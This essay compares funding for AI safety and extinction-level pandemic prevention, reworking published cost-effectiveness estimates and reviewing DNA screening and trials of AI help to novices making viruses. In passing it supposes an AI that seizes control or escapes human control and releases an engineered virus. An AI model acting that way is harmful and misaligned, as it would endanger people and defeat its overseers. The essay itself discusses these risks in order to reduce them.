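Funders of pandemic preparedness can set targets of a kind that AI governance lacks. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the 2030 aims of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate buyers to face little cost or delay, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are careless. Outsiders could check most of these targets, but meeting them would not show how much the risk of extinction had fallen.

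Governments spend a lot on health security in general. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the American government expected to spend almost $13 billion on it in 2017. That is nearly nine times the known philanthropic total for AI safety in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain now has a £165 million national programme on AI and biosecurity. The programme includes £100 million for a laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

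80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* points out that little of the world's health-security money goes to the worst pandemics. In 2017 the treaty banning biological weapons had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year to run, while the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. A donor who looks only at total health-security spending would miss how neglected extinction-level pandemics are.

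### Where the 5,000-fold gap comes from

Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives $100 would save in expectation in each cause. For pandemics, they start with a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the next century and suppose that $250 billion would cut that risk by 1%, or about one in 2.2 million. With 10¹⁴ future people, that saves 45 million lives in expectation, or 0.018 per $100, which they round to 0.02. This is slightly fewer than bednets save, and their estimate for AI is 100 lives per $100.

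The gap is about 5,500-fold, or 5,000-fold with the rounded figure. It is the product of two ratios. The assumed risk from AI, 0.1%, is 22 times the assumed risk from pandemics, and the assumed cost of cutting the risk by 1% is 250 times as high for pandemics.

Most of the factor of 22 comes from using different methods for the two risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the pandemic risk in three ways:

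- They used a survey from a 2008 conference at Oxford, whose participants gave a median chance of 2% that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.
- They took estimates of how often research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic, then multiplied by a 1 in 10,000 chance that such a pandemic would end humanity. They call that last figure "somewhat arbitrary".
- They extrapolated from past terrorism and wars. Biological and chemical attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, and they extended this pattern to attacks that kill over five billion people.

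Greaves and MacAskill leave out the survey and average the other two estimates. (Adding the terrorism and war figures, then taking geometric means, reproduces their 1 in 22,000.) But Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that methods based on history "fail to account for the primary source of future risk", which is new technology. For AI, by contrast, Greaves and MacAskill start from surveys and then go well below them. Participants at the 2008 conference also gave a median of 5% for AI, so they rated AI 2.5 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, rather than 22 times.

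The factor of 250 compares two different kinds of spending. The $1 billion for AI is "carefully targeted", and the estimate of its effect is a judgement without hard evidence. The $250 billion would pay for a century of improvements to ordinary human and animal health systems. The World Bank had estimated that bringing these systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the spending over a century. They lowered the benefit to 1% for extinction risks because they expected anyone designing a disease capable of causing extinction to make it defeat medical defences. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the cost is at the extreme upper end and that the programme was not meant specifically to prevent extinction.

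The table applies their method to other inputs. The last three rows assume that $1 billion of targeted work would cut either risk by 1%.

| Assumptions | Pandemics: lives per $100 | AI: lives per $100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's own figures | 0.018 | 100 | 5,500 |
| Risks from the 2008 survey (2% and 5%) | 8 | 5,000 | 625 |
| Ord's risks (one in thirty and one in ten) | 13 | 10,000 | 750 |
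| Greaves and MacAskill's risks, equal costs | 4.5 | 100 | 22 |
| 2008 survey risks, equal costs | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Ord's risks, equal costs | 3,300 | 10,000 | 3 |

The assumption of equal costs is as much a guess as the 1% for AI. Targeted biosecurity might be much cheaper than the World Bank's programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think there are probably cheaper ways to reduce the extreme risks, but they don't estimate what any of them would achieve. So the published comparison gives very little reason to think AI safety is thousands of times better. If returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar for AI safety has also fallen 33-fold since 2021, which would more than cancel a lead of 2.5 or 3 times. Biosecurity might therefore already be ahead at the margin, though Coefficient Giving is expanding its work there too.

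The World Bank's programme also has benefits that the extinction calculation leaves out. Suppose the century would otherwise bring one pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million people. A 20% chance of preventing it would save 10 million lives in expectation, or 0.004 lives per $100. That is only a sixth of the figure for bednets, but it does not depend on a guess about extinction risk.

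For a government that discounts future benefits, the choice of risk estimate matters even more. At discount rates of 1–5% a year, Millett and Snyder-Beattie find that saving a year of life through this programme costs between $770 and $52,000 if the survey is right. Rich countries often consider anything under $100,000 reasonable for a year of life. If either of the lower estimates is right, the cost is between $110,000 and $16 million, and ordinary health care is better value.

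### Questions that biosecurity has not answered

Agreeing on a goal doesn't settle how to reach it. Screening software has mostly looked for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but a new sequence could do the same harm without resembling them. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that American suppliers would soon have to judge sequences by what they do, but that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The November policy assigns this problem to the institute that tests the software, though NTI notes that the institute's duties depend on funding.

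Some pandemic research is also disputed. Gain-of-function experiments give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study them. This work might help people prepare for a natural outbreak, but it might also cause an outbreak by accident. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the head of the American National Institutes of Health, who considers some of this research too risky to pursue. AI safety research faces a similar charge that work meant to prevent a disaster could bring it closer.

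Biosecurity funders also cannot say how much risk their money removes. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie knew of no study that had measured how much American health-security spending reduced the chance of a pandemic. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) is a long list of open questions for one country alone.

Biosecurity therefore also has technical and strategic uncertainties. Its clearest difference from AI safety is that its experts don't disagree about goals. That difference matters less for premise 5 than it seems to, because most AI safety money also goes to technical and strategic work. However, the technical and strategic questions are harder in AI safety. A screening company can test its software by sending itself a disguised order, but nobody can safely test whether a very powerful AI would seize control if it had the chance.

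The messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines against COVID-19 are the best example in pandemic preparedness of research that proved useful because it started early. mRNA is the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it coded for. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the molecule so that it provoked a much weaker unwanted immune reaction. Other scientists developed fatty particles to carry it into cells and worked out how to stabilise the spike protein of earlier coronaviruses. After Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines before the end of the year.

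No amount of money could have compressed those thirty years of experiments into a few months of 2020. So the history supports premise 4, but mostly for research that could be useful in many situations. Karikó was interested in mRNA as a treatment, not as a defence against pandemics, and for years she struggled to win grants. A donor in 1995 who wanted to prepare for a pandemic would have had trouble finding her, and might instead have funded work on an HIV vaccine, which researchers have sought since the 1980s without success.

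By 2017 it was easier to see what would help prepare for a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended "generalized vaccine templates" that scientists could adapt to a new disease, three years before mRNA vaccines showed that the idea worked. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably a method that works across several AI designs, such as a reliable test of whether a monitor misses bad behaviour.

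### Whether AI helps people make pathogens

The two causes overlap because AI could help someone start a pandemic. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are doing more to test their models for this danger and to control who can use them. This is difficult because much of the knowledge that would help someone make a weapon also helps scientists make vaccines.

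The largest experiment on the question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading language models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 access to the internet only.

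Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. Its members also tended to get further before stopping. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

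These results are less reassuring than they look. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had four hours of training with the models, so practised users might have done better. On the other hand, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

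In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that in one task, joining pieces of DNA, lack of practical skill may have been less of a problem than the original records suggested. Those records indicated that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them succeeded. But only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among people with a workable plan may have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

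AI helped novices much more on work they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), some participants had several models and up to 13 hours, and they beat experts on several tests. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity workers should not rely on an attacker's inexperience in the laboratory to prevent an attack. They may be right, but only a new trial with current models could show how much of the barrier remains.

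If AI does raise the danger, the two causes become hard to separate. An AI company that stops its models from helping people make biological weapons is doing both AI safety and biosecurity. DNA screening may also protect people from an AI that has escaped human control. One objection to scenarios in which such an AI releases a virus is that somebody would have to make the virus, and screening could make that harder. Suppose Ord's 10% estimate for AI is right and a fifth of those catastrophes would involve an engineered disease. That adds 2 percentage points to the 3.3 for engineered pandemics, so screening would be relevant to about 60% more risk than the pandemic figure alone. Screening would prevent less of this added risk if an AI that couldn't get a virus used another weapon instead.

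The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have signed an open letter asking for laws that require screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). RAND, an American research organisation, thinks no single safeguard would be enough, Hindustan Times reports. It recommends restricting access to AI tools as well as screening orders and watching for misuse.

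### The case for funding both

A small donor who wants to do the most expected good should give her whole gift to AI safety if it is even slightly better at the margin than pandemic preparedness. Investors spread their money because a large loss hurts them more than an equal gain helps. She has no such reason to split her gift, because a second life saved is worth as much as the first.

Large funders are in a different position because their own spending brings diminishing returns. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, the risks are 5% for AI and 2% for pandemics, and doubling the money in either field would remove the same fraction of its risk. Suppose also that funders spend $1.5 billion on AI safety and $300 million (an invented figure) on preventing extinction-level pandemics. The next dollar would then do twice as much good in pandemic prevention, even though AI is the bigger danger.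 Pandemic prevention would remain the better choice until its funding reached $600 million, after which a funder should increase both together. But if AI were 22 times as dangerous as pandemics, the next dollar would do over four times as much good in AI safety.

A large funder should also keep both fields going because these inputs are uncertain. The estimates may change quickly, for example after a trial with better models, and a funder can move money between fields much faster than it can train virologists or find experienced grantmakers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie want more research on the size of the risk before anyone spends very large sums on reducing it.

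Someone with a person-affecting view has a stronger longtermist reason to work on AI than on extinction-level pandemics, but someone who distrusts estimates of AI risk can support better disease detection because it helps with ordinary outbreaks. A funder who takes both positions seriously might give something to each cause, even if her best estimate favours AI.

These arguments do not justify spending the whole budget on extinction risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that eradicating smallpox cost about $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars and probably saved millions of lives, so a funder who considered only extinction risks would have missed a very cost-effective project. Governments have even less need to choose between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and the package that Shulman and Thornley propose in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* includes both.

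For someone choosing a career, personal fit often matters more than the difference in value between the two causes. A virologist would need years of retraining to move into AI safety, while a machine-learning researcher could start almost immediately. Even if a year of equally good work is three times as valuable in AI safety, the virologist should stay in pandemic preparedness if she would be more than three times as productive there.
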